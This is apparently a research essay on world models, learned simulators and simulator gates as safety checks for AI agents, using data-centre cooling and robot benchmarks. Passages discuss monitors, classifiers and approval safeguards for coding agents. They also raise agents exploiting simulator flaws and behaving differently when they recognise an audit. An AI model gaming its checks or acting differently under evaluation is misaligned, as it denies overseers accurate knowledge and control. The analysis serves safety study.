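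The slides for that lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), set out the design. The agent first compresses its sensor readings into a description of the present state. It then considers a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalise unsafe states along the way. The agent searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. In Meta AI's earlier account, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the agent takes only the first action of the best sequence and can then plan again from the new state.

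Long plans need several levels of detail. In LeCun's example, someone in a New York office wants to get to Paris. A high-level model predicts that going to the airport will help, and getting there becomes the subgoal for a lower-level model that deals with the street and the taxi. The high-level model can predict further ahead because it leaves out most of the detail.

In the 2022 design, the agent can revise its world model but not the definition of what it must avoid. Engineers hard-wire that definition as an "intrinsic cost", which covers damage to the agent and violations of fixed rules of behaviour. A separate, trainable part of the agent learns to predict this cost.

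LeCun's slides list "world simulators" and "digital twins" among the things a world model should not be. He objects to their level of detail. Video of a room contains far more detail than anyone can predict, and he thinks trying to predict every pixel is wasteful. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares his approach to the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of every molecule. His networks learn which details to drop while they learn to predict.

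A network trained to discard whatever it can't predict might discard something that matters for safety. For example, a loose door that swings open at random is hard to predict, but it may also be what overheats a server rack. A guardrail can't penalise a danger that the model's description of the state leaves out. Engineers also leave details out of simulators, but they choose which ones and can record their choices.

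The guardrails are still vague. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on the design, notes that LeCun does not specify the safety terms. The 2026 slides show where guardrails would fit but don't define any. But the commentary also argues that an agent with a separate world model and explicit plans would be easier to interpret, as long as people could make sense of the model's internal states.

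A guardrail and a simulator gate can enforce the same 27 °C limit but protect the building differently. LeCun's planner uses one learned model both to find a plan and to check it, so if the model underestimates the temperature in a corner, the check will miss the error. A gate with a separately built simulator has some chance of catching it. A planner that adds the guardrail cost to the task cost may also accept a small violation in return for a large saving, unless engineers set the penalty high enough to prevent this.

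LeCun also wants agents to experiment. He says a future system should estimate how reliable its predictions are, try actions with uncertain results, and correct its model when it is wrong. Babies do this when they drop toys from a high chair. Google's cooling system instead discarded actions with low confidence estimates, which is safer in a working data centre but gives the model less to learn from. LeCun has a commercial stake in the question, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

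### Silver and Sutton on experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue more broadly against relying on what people already know. Their example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had produced over many years, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. They expect many kinds of agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. Such an agent could plan with a world model and update it whenever a prediction failed.

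Silver and Sutton object in particular to human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen what it does. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. They are discussing rewards in training, but the objection also applies to a gate. Suppose an unusual fan pattern would save energy safely, but the approved simulator wrongly predicts overheating. The gate blocks the pattern every time, so nobody collects the measurements that would expose the error. Engineers can detect wrongly approved actions when servers overheat, but to find wrongly refused ones they have to run some of the refused actions under controlled conditions.

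Silver and Sutton say that earlier agents, trained in simulators with clear rewards, did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. Meta's cooling policy did transfer from a simulator to real buildings, but its task was narrow and its goal easy to measure. Together, these claims suggest that simulators work best for narrow problems with measurable goals, such as cooling a data centre.

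Silver and Sutton argue that learning from experience has some safety advantages. An agent that keeps learning can work around a broken part, while a fixed system might carry on unchanged. The agent could also notice that people are unhappy with its behaviour and change course, and its developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Silver and Sutton also concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act autonomously for long periods, and that agents which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

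Most of those advantages depend on surviving the mistake, as when a cooling agent lets a rack run one degree too warm for five minutes and learns from the result. An agent has little chance to learn from a mistake as severe as an explosion that destroys its laboratory, so the outcome has to be predicted before it acts. The question is then whether a learned model can predict it well enough.

### What learned simulators can do in 2026

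Current learned simulators differ in what they predict. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes models that predict future observations, such as video frames, from models that predict a compressed description of the state, as LeCun's do. It also treats language models as implicit world models.

Language models are well suited to modeling software because both the actions and the results are text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models built to simulate the environments in which general agents work. The systems Yang reviews include one that predicts what a program will do without running it. Another estimates how well a proposed machine-learning solution will perform, which spares the agent hours of training for each idea it compares.

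Other models imitate what appears on a screen. In one of Yang's examples, a generated slide-presentation program looks almost identical to the real one, and an agent can click through it without affecting anyone's files. But the model only approximates what happens behind the screen, such as the processing of a payment, so an agent may learn to expect a payment to be confirmed when the real bank would refuse it.

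A video model can show what a camera would see after each of a robot's movements, and a second model can judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. Researchers can also add an unfamiliar object to the simulated scene to test how the robot's policy handles it. V-JEPA 2, described in LeCun's slides, learned from a million hours of unlabelled video, and his colleagues then adapted it to plan a robot's actions. For some learned simulators, researchers have compared robots' simulated results with their results on real equipment. Those comparisons are better evidence of accuracy than realistic pictures are.

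Some learned simulators depend on written ones. LeCun and Manyika discuss work by Shirley Ho at the Flatiron Institute, in which a detailed physics simulation of a small cube of space supplies the training data for a neural network. The network then predicts what happens in such cubes quickly enough to simulate much larger volumes. The statistical part of the DCVerse twin also depends on a written simulator. In such cases, the learned model can inherit any mistake in the written simulator's equations.

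Yang also trained video models of four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, on robot and human data. The training loss, a measure of how badly a model fits its training data, fell with each increase in size. That suggests larger models would fit the data even better, but a lower loss doesn't show that a model predicts the effects of unfamiliar actions. The same paper lists known weaknesses of video models. They invent things, may fail on a new scene or instruction, and accumulate errors over long predictions. Agents can also learn to exploit the models' flaws.

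Language agents have a related problem even without a separate simulator. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe how such an agent imagines the results of its next few steps and can then treat an imagined state as fact. They added a small model trained only to predict transitions from one state to the next, and kept the agent's plans consistent with it. Success rates improved on all four of their planning benchmarks. These benchmarks represent the environment as a graph of states and links, which is much simpler than most workplaces, but the result favours an explicit model over one implicit in the agent's own network.

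### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents in one broad class cannot do without a world model of their own. A regulator who distrusted self-built world models therefore could not simply require these agents to do without them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could act intelligently by responding to what it senses, but the proof rules this out for agents in that class.

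The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth. The agent's failure rate, δ, is defined relative to the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could reach. If the best agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

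The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. It assumes that the agent can see the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Some sequence of actions must also lead from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. A data centre where a server can burn out for good, or where filters slowly clog, fits these assumptions only approximately.

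Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that someone who can observe the agent's choices can recover an estimate of *P* with an error no larger than

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a standby pump starts with probability *P* each time the agent switches it on. An examiner gives the agent the goal of either pressing button A and then seeing the pump start at most 60 times in 100 attempts, or pressing button B and then seeing it start more than 60 times. The agent must choose a button before the attempts begin, and the better choice depends on *P*. If *P* is 0.7, the pump will very likely start more than 60 times, so a competent agent presses B.

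The examiner then repeats the question with other thresholds. At 80, the agent presses A because more than 80 starts is unlikely. A perfect agent switches from B to A at a threshold of 70, and 70 out of 100 gives an estimate of 0.7. The examiner only needs to know which button the agent would press first, so nobody has to run the pump. An agent with a higher failure rate may choose wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise.

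With *n* = 101 and δ = 0, the formula reduces to the square root of 2*P*(1 − *P*)/100. The bound is tight for common events and loose for rare ones:

| True probability *P* | Largest error at *n* = 101 | Error as a share of *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141% |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% |

If the pump starts half the time, the examiner's estimate will be between about 0.43 and 0.57. If an action makes a chiller fail one time in a thousand, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.0055. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard at this depth without having learned that the failure is possible. To bring the largest error down to half of *P* for that event, the agent would have to handle goals with about 8,000 subgoals. A capable agent must learn the common transitions, but not necessarily the rare ones that safety engineers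 mostly worry about.

Richens and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable agent must have learned an accurate world model if it can pursue long enough goals. For example, an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but if it does this on goals of depth 1,001, the bound on the error in its world model is the same as for a perfect agent at depth 101.

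They also tested agents that break the theorem's conditions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result is therefore less fragile than its assumptions suggest, though the test environment was very small.

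An agent needs a world model only for goals that take several steps. Theorem 2 shows that an agent whose goals must be met immediately after its first action can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities. For example, a fan controller might know that a higher speed is always the best way to cool an aisle in the next minute without representing how likely any speed is to succeed.

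A cooling policy trained for one fixed objective may also fall outside Theorem 1, because nobody can give it a range of other goals. The theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. LeCun's complaint that language agents can't predict the results of their actions is therefore hard to reconcile with their success at varied, many-step tasks, but he could still say that they don't search through those predictions properly.

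### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which ARIA funded, first allows the agent to choose at random. The proof then requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flipped a coin between buttons A and B would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would carry no information about the pump. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the better button when the odds differ enough, so the examiner can look for the threshold where its preference changes.

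Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most 60 starts in 100" counts as a huge number of alternatives, one for every possible order of starts and failures. The new version uses goals with only two alternatives, such as one start in a single attempt or no starts in 100 attempts. Rare events remain a problem. If the agent is perfect and the true probability is 0.001, an examiner using that example would estimate zero and could guarantee only that the true figure is below about 0.034.

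The second extension is to environments that the agent can't fully see. The goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds, and Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover. For example, if a hot corner has no temperature sensor and operators judge the agent only by sensor readings, the agent may do its job perfectly and contain no information about that corner.

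In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (ICML 2026), Goyal and Yadav prove that an agent learns a model of what it will observe if it is optimal on a rich enough set of goals and its environment returns to its starting point between episodes. The resets can be approximate, which adds a small, bounded error. Resetting is easy in a software test environment but hard in a data center, where the servers are still warm when an episode ends.

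### What a rule can govern

These results limit what a rule about simulators can achieve. A regulator can decide which model must be used to approve an action before an agent takes it, but can't also require a general, far-sighted agent to have no world model of its own, because the agent could not do its tasks without one. Removing the component labelled "world model" would not help, since the information could remain in the network that picks the actions.

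Advocates of a simulator gate can reply that the agent is free to learn its own world model, because the gate restricts only which actions go through. They are right about authorisation, but the operator is left with two models that may disagree. If the agent's model is better, the agent might propose actions that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

Richens and colleagues suggest recovering world models from capable agents to help with safety, especially in fields where the agent understands the environment better than its supervisors do. Engineers could compare a recovered model with the validated simulator and investigate where they differ. Suppose the simulator gives a 2 percent chance that a fan setting will overheat a server, and the recovered model gives 20 percent. If the true probability were 2 percent, the recovered estimate could be off by only about two percentage points with *n*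 = 101 and δ = 0. Either the simulator is wrong or the agent is less competent than the engineers assumed, and a test in the building could show which.

The same comparison would miss a mistake about a rare failure. If the probability of that failure is 0.1 percent in the simulator and 0.5 percent in the recovered model, the difference is within the possible error. The recovered model may also fail when the building changes. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve any goal in one environment without learning which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, but may need to know this to adapt to a new environment. After the owner installs new racks, both models would need new measurements.

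Nobody has yet shown that the comparison works on an agent of practical size. The examiner has to give the agent many artificial goals, and real environments have far more than 20 states. The method also assumes that the agent pursues those goals as competently as it does its ordinary work. If an agent recognised the goals as an audit and behaved differently, the recovered model would describe neither the building nor the agent's usual behaviour.

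## The case for treating simulation as one kind of evidence among several

A validated simulator and a model recovered from an agent can agree with each other and with every measurement so far, yet both can still make wrong predictions about the future. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explain why in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They wrote about models of rock and groundwater that government agencies were using to judge whether a site in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. They concluded that observations can confirm such a model in part but can never show it to be true, and they had no doubt that the same is true of many models in artificial intelligence.

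The argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, everything that affects the answer is written down. The ground under Nevada is an open system, because modellers can measure it in only a few places and have to assume the rest. When a prediction fails, they know that something is wrong, though not always what. A successful prediction may be weaker evidence than it seems, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel.

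Suppose a faulty sensor reads the data centre's supply air as one degree warmer than it is, and the cooling simulator leaves out a leak of hot air that adds one degree at the servers. The two errors cancel, so the simulator predicts the inlet temperature correctly in every trial. Once a technician replaces the sensor, every forecast will be one degree too low.

Modellers often tune a model on half of their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fails the test, so the modellers tune it again and end up using the test data for tuning too. They cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists checked a groundwater model's forecasts against what had happened. The forecasts were inaccurate in all five, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in conditions.

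Other scientists disagreed about how much to conclude from this. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors called validation essential, some called it impossible and some thought a model could only be proved wrong. The disagreement is partly about what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues were attacking official definitions under which a validated model reflects how the world really behaves. Validating a model for a stated use means showing only that its predictions were close enough under the conditions tested, although Oreskes and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide what is close enough.

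The argument is also weaker when feedback is quick. No one can wait long enough to check a forecast for the whole life of a nuclear waste repository. A cooling simulator forecasts only an hour ahead, and engineers can compare hundreds of its forecasts a day with sensor readings, so they would notice a constant one-degree error by the evening. Oreskes and colleagues themselves think models are useful for exploring "what if" questions and for showing where to measure next. They also say that a model deserves more confidence as it passes more tests, and more varied ones, including tests under conditions that seem irrelevant to its intended use.

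### Dickson's objection to guarantees

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) similarly argues against mathematical guarantees about the physical world. One of his examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that design bugs would not make a landing computer fail. Their proof did not cover the descent itself, or even a defective transistor in the same computer. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk of failure, so a perfect proof about the software would leave the other four fifths.

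He thinks nobody can build the model at all for many of the worst dangers. To prove a new virus harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a measured starting point. Scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes.

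Dickson overstates what some of his opponents promise when he writes that most of them hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez-Suñé replied that the guaranteed safe AI framework allows a safety specification to include probabilities of harm. Dickson's quotations for the zero-failure claim come from an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers the virus example with a simpler test. The model could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and pass the virus only if no pairing would let it enter a cell. This test would wrongly block some gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body or predicting how ill a patient would become. Ammann also limits the framework to fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour does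 not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not think it suits chatbots.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he adds that advocates describe narrow, well-understood fields when asked whether the method is feasible, and near-future AI in general when asked why it matters. That criticism is weak for a data centre, the kind of system Ammann has in mind, but much stronger for an agent that deals with the public.

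### Who checks the learned environment

Zhang and colleagues turned similar doubts into a policy proposal in a July 2026 issue brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Rules for AI have mostly covered the content that systems generate and agents' authority to act. Under the proposal, oversight would also cover whether a learned environment is accurate enough for its intended use. An error in the environment passes unnoticed into every system developers train in it and every certificate that relies on it.

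Their example is a car that learns to drive too fast because it trains in a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. If its makers then test it in the same model, it scores well, and even ten thousand such tests would not reveal the problem. A simulator gate has the same weakness if it checks an agent in the simulator where the agent trained, as DCVerse does with its policies.

Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark good enough for approving a world model for safety-critical use, so they want regulators to keep requiring field tests. Someone other than the developer should run the evaluation and choose its conditions, but this is hard to arrange. A city that buys a self-driving shuttle may find that the most useful simulator belongs to the vendor, because it depends on private details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. The city then can't tell a robust shuttle from one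 that does well only in the conditions the vendor picked. After deployment, operators should report incidents and keep a timestamped record of what the system perceived, inferred and did.

The brief also concedes that simulation is often the only practical way to test rare and dangerous situations at scale. It does not come from opponents of the technology. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote it, runs World Labs, a company that builds world models, and HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google.

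Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a post from the same month, ties the duty to validate to a model's use and not to its type. The duty begins when the model's output moves equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certificate. The post ends with questions for anyone deploying such a system:

- What must the environment represent for this use, and what real-world evidence shows that it does?
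- Where does it stop being reliable, and what happens when the system gets there?
- Has anyone independent tested whether performance carries over to the real world?
- Who approved the evidence, and who can stop the deployment if it proves inadequate?

Few developers of existing simulator gates could answer all of these questions. DCVerse's published calibration errors don't cover server inlet temperature, and VERID's developers discovered one of their simulator's limits when a dilution failed.

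### Safeguards outside the simulator

If passing in simulation is not enough, other safeguards have to catch what the simulator misses. The best figures on how well these work come from software agents.

Staged release means giving a system to a few users, or to one hall of a data centre, before everyone depends on it. Anthropic did this with "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether each command may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for one group of customers in March and general availability in July. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company made the mode the default on several plans in August, after outside testers had tried to defeat it.

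A staged release can mislead if the small stage differs from the large one. When an agent in one hall switches off a chiller to save power, the chillers in other halls may make up for it. If agents in all ten halls do this on the same hot afternoon, there is no spare cooling left. A month-long trial will also miss harm that takes a year to appear.

Operators can also limit an agent's freedom to actions they can undo. But the same action may be reversible one day and not the next. Git, a program that tracks versions of code, has a command that returns files to their last saved version. The command is harmless if the programmer has saved everything, but otherwise it can destroy a day's work. Anthropic therefore shows its classifier the state of the files before such a command runs. In the data centre, an operator can speed the fans up again within a minute but can't restore a server that has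 burned out. Deciding which actions are reversible requires predicting their effects, so this safeguard needs a small world model of its own.

A hard limit needs no prediction while the agent is running. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, Omohundro gives the example of DNA synthesis machines that would make only sequences on an approved list. A biosafety board could decide in advance which sequences are safe, and Omohundro says he never proposed that software should do this. People would still make the prediction, but earlier and with more time. The list would be of little use to a laboratory that creates new sequences.

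Hard limits also take work to maintain, and users loosen them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools, safe but laborious, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code.

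Human approval works badly for routine actions. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its requests. To test how carefully people read these requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, with a rate of about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic has a product to promote, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude asks them to approve.

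Supporters of this approach often compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two safeguards each fail at most once in *n* cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. Anthropic's experiment shows why independence matters. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught six. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A simulator and a field test can also miss the same problems. If engineers calibrate the simulator on data from a mild spring and run the field test in the same spring, neither will show what happens in a heatwave.

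### Actions that nobody can try on a small scale

Staged release does not help when the first full trial may do the damage. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. The designers had left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and it turned out to supply most of the energy. Human approval could not have helped much, because whoever approved the test relied on the same faulty prediction.

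When no small trial is possible, Ord and colleagues recommend making several predictions that do not share assumptions. They discuss a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Its first argument was that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate, it would still have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous in the way critics feared, which seemed impossible under known physics. If it could lose its charge after all, similar black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

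Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a theory predicts the right number of smaller accidents, which happen often enough for people to tally. For the data centre, engineers could check whether a model that gives the odds of losing a whole hall also gives the right odds of one rack overheating.

Even with these precautions, people who treat simulation as only one kind of evidence have to rely on models most heavily where mistakes would do the most harm. Otherwise they have to forbid the action, and their position implies that they should do this more often than supporters of the simulator gate would. Each time they forbid an action, they give up whatever it would have achieved.

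### Is the world too complex to model?

Much then depends on whether a good enough model is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough, even in principle, because of chaotic dynamics and similar problems.

A model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and someone proves that a plan is safe according to the model. The plan should then be safe in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the cooling agent acts every five minutes and ε is one in a thousand, that minimum is 98.8 percent for an hour but only 75 percent for a day. Reaching 99 percent for a year would require an ε of about one in ten million. The real risk may be lower, since not every error in the model leads to an overheated server. Ammann favours guarantees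 that cover short periods, which can make each forecast more accurate because it starts from fresh measurements, but the remaining errors still add up over the year.

The formula also needs a value for ε, and any argument for that value could be mistaken. Ord and colleagues express the problem as an equation in which *X* is a catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

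Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. An argument can allow for errors in its parts but not fully for its own failure. The first reply therefore works for known uncertainties, such as how heavily customers will use the servers, but not for a process that the model leaves out. Castle Bravo's designers gave a range for its yield, but the actual yield was almost twice the top of that range.

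Ammann would cover such omissions with a run-time monitor and a fallback controller. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The guarantee holds only relative to the model, so a monitor still makes sense. But a monitor would not have helped at Castle Bravo, because no fallback could have acted in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the AI systems people fear most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if a system can do this, the world must be predictable enough to model. The proof by Richens and colleagues supports part of this, since it shows that agents of a similar kind must contain a world model. But that model might exist only inside an agent that nobody trusts, and the known method for extracting it is least precise about rare events. A model that is good enough for an attack may also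 be too narrow for defence, because an attacker needs to know about only one weakness, while a defender needs to know about all of them. The argument also addresses only deliberate harm, and an agent can cause accidental harm, such as overheating a server, because its model is bad.

Finally, they reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The safeguards above do all rest on assumptions. Staged release, for instance, assumes that the small stage resembles the large one. But some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A switch that cuts the power to a rack at 40 °C depends mainly on a working sensor and relay, and a technician can test both in an afternoon. An airflow simulator depends on assumptions about every duct and filter in the building.

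Dalrymple and colleagues go further, saying that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing can. The switch is a modest counterexample, because it protects the rack from overheating without predicting the temperature. But it does so by turning the servers off, and if a hospital depends on them, someone has to predict the effects of the shutdown.

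## How well success in a simulator predicts success in the world

Researchers can measure how well success in a simulator predicts success in reality by running the same agent on the same tasks in both and counting how often the results agree. Most of these studies are about robots, but some published in 2026 cover smart homes and customer service.

The usual measure is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between an agent's success rates in the simulator and in the world. This gap can be zero even when the simulator predicts individual outcomes poorly. Suppose a cooling agent keeps the servers cool in 90 of 100 simulated hours, and in 90 of the same 100 hours in the building. The gap is zero, but if the agent succeeded in the simulator in all ten of the hours when it failed in the building, then ten of its 90 simulated successes, or 11 percent, did not carry over to the building.

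Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call this percentage the false clearance risk:

False clearance risk = P(fails in reality | passes in the simulator)

A simulator gate allows any action that passes in the simulator, so it depends on how often those actions also succeed in the world. Most robot studies instead report success rates and rankings, which are easier to collect.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of failed transfer into four kinds. In an observation gap, the agent receives different information in reality, for instance from a temperature sensor that reads a degree too low. In an action gap, a command has a different or later effect, as when a fan takes 20 seconds to slow down. In a transition gap, the environment responds differently, perhaps because hot air leaks into an aisle. In a reward gap, the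 score leaves out something people care about, such as wear on the fans.

### Software that engineers can copy

Simulators are most likely to be accurate for agents that work only with software, because engineers can often use a copy of the real system. Some commands offer a dry run, which lists the changes they would make without making them. An engineer can also restore last night's backup of a customer database on a separate machine and let the agent delete records there first. For computer networks, engineers use emulators, which run the real devices' software on ordinary computers. Microsoft's CrystalNet, presented in 2017, does this for large production networks.

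Emulators, which run real software, can reveal side effects that nobody thought to model. *COHORT* (2026), which describes a system for testing defences against cyberattacks, contrasts them with simulators that reduce a network to an abstract graph. In such a simulator, blocking a connection changes only what the programmers specified, so a test might not show that the block also cuts off a payroll server. The COHORT system runs network vendors' own device images, applies a proposed defence, replays the attack and checks that the machines can still reach one another. It also leaves earlier defences in place, since two changes that work separately can interfere with each other.

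Copies are less reliable under heavy load and where the real system depends on outside services. *An Exhaustive Survey on P4 Programmable Data Plane Switches* (2021) notes that emulators measure inaccurately when traffic is heavy, and that a small copy may behave differently from the full network. A copy of a database can contain every record but still lack the bank that answers payment requests. Liu and colleagues, who call this kind of mismatch a transition gap, therefore want developers to test agents with timeouts and incomplete replies, because an agent that has only received perfect responses may not know how to recover.

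The copy doesn't include the users either. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which agents had to fill in the values that a program needs to carry out a request. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 percent for GPT-5 and from 5.5 to 46.5 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents often understood the request and chose the right program, but entered values in Chinese where the program expected English. Engineers who tested a perfect copy of the program only with English requests would have missed this observation gap.

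### Robots: the right order but the wrong rates

No simulator can copy a robot's surroundings exactly. The classic remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's colours, lighting, weights and friction during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. Tobin and colleagues used it in 2017 to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. The method makes a policy more tolerant of a poor simulator, but it doesn't improve the simulator's forecast for a particular action, so it helps more with training than with deciding which actions to allow.

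Recent studies mostly test whether a simulator can be used to tell good policies from bad ones. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested a video generator trained further on robot data. Given a scene and a series of movements, it predicts what a two-armed robot's four cameras will record. In the simulator, eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy attempted five tasks across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The team compared these results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

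The team then changed the scenes and compared predicted with real success under each kind of change. For its best policy, the two had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly in step. The simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most and a distracting soft toy the least. It also generated impossible events. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A video model's next frame is both the new state of the simulated world and what the policy sees, so such an error is both a transition gap and an observation gap.

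Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, published counts that come closer to what a gate needs. Five policies attempted the same 45 tabletop layouts in a digital twin and on a cheap robot arm, for a total of 225 real trials. The twin put all five in the right order. The best succeeded in 84 percent of simulated trials and 64 percent of real ones, and the worst in 24 and 16 percent. The individual trials agreed less well:

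| | Succeeded on the real arm | Failed on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the twin | 69 | 57 |
| Failed in the twin | 10 | 89 |

The false clearance risk was therefore 57 out of 126, or 45 percent. A gate built on this twin would have been right on 90 percent of the trials it blocked and wrong on almost half of those it released. Some of the 57 failures may be bad luck, because each policy tried each layout only once in the simulator and once on the real arm, and might not have succeeded twice even on the same arm. But many happened because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. One policy put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. Engineers could narrow this transition gap by matching the simulated bin's weight to the real one's.

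Hickok advises treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success, but real success can exceed it. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34 percent of simulated ones, though the simulator did not misrank any of the policies on that task. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the simulator identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were wrong by 31 percentage points on average. Such errors are tolerable when a developer is choosing between two policies, but not when a simulator is used as a gate to decide whether a particular action is safe enough.

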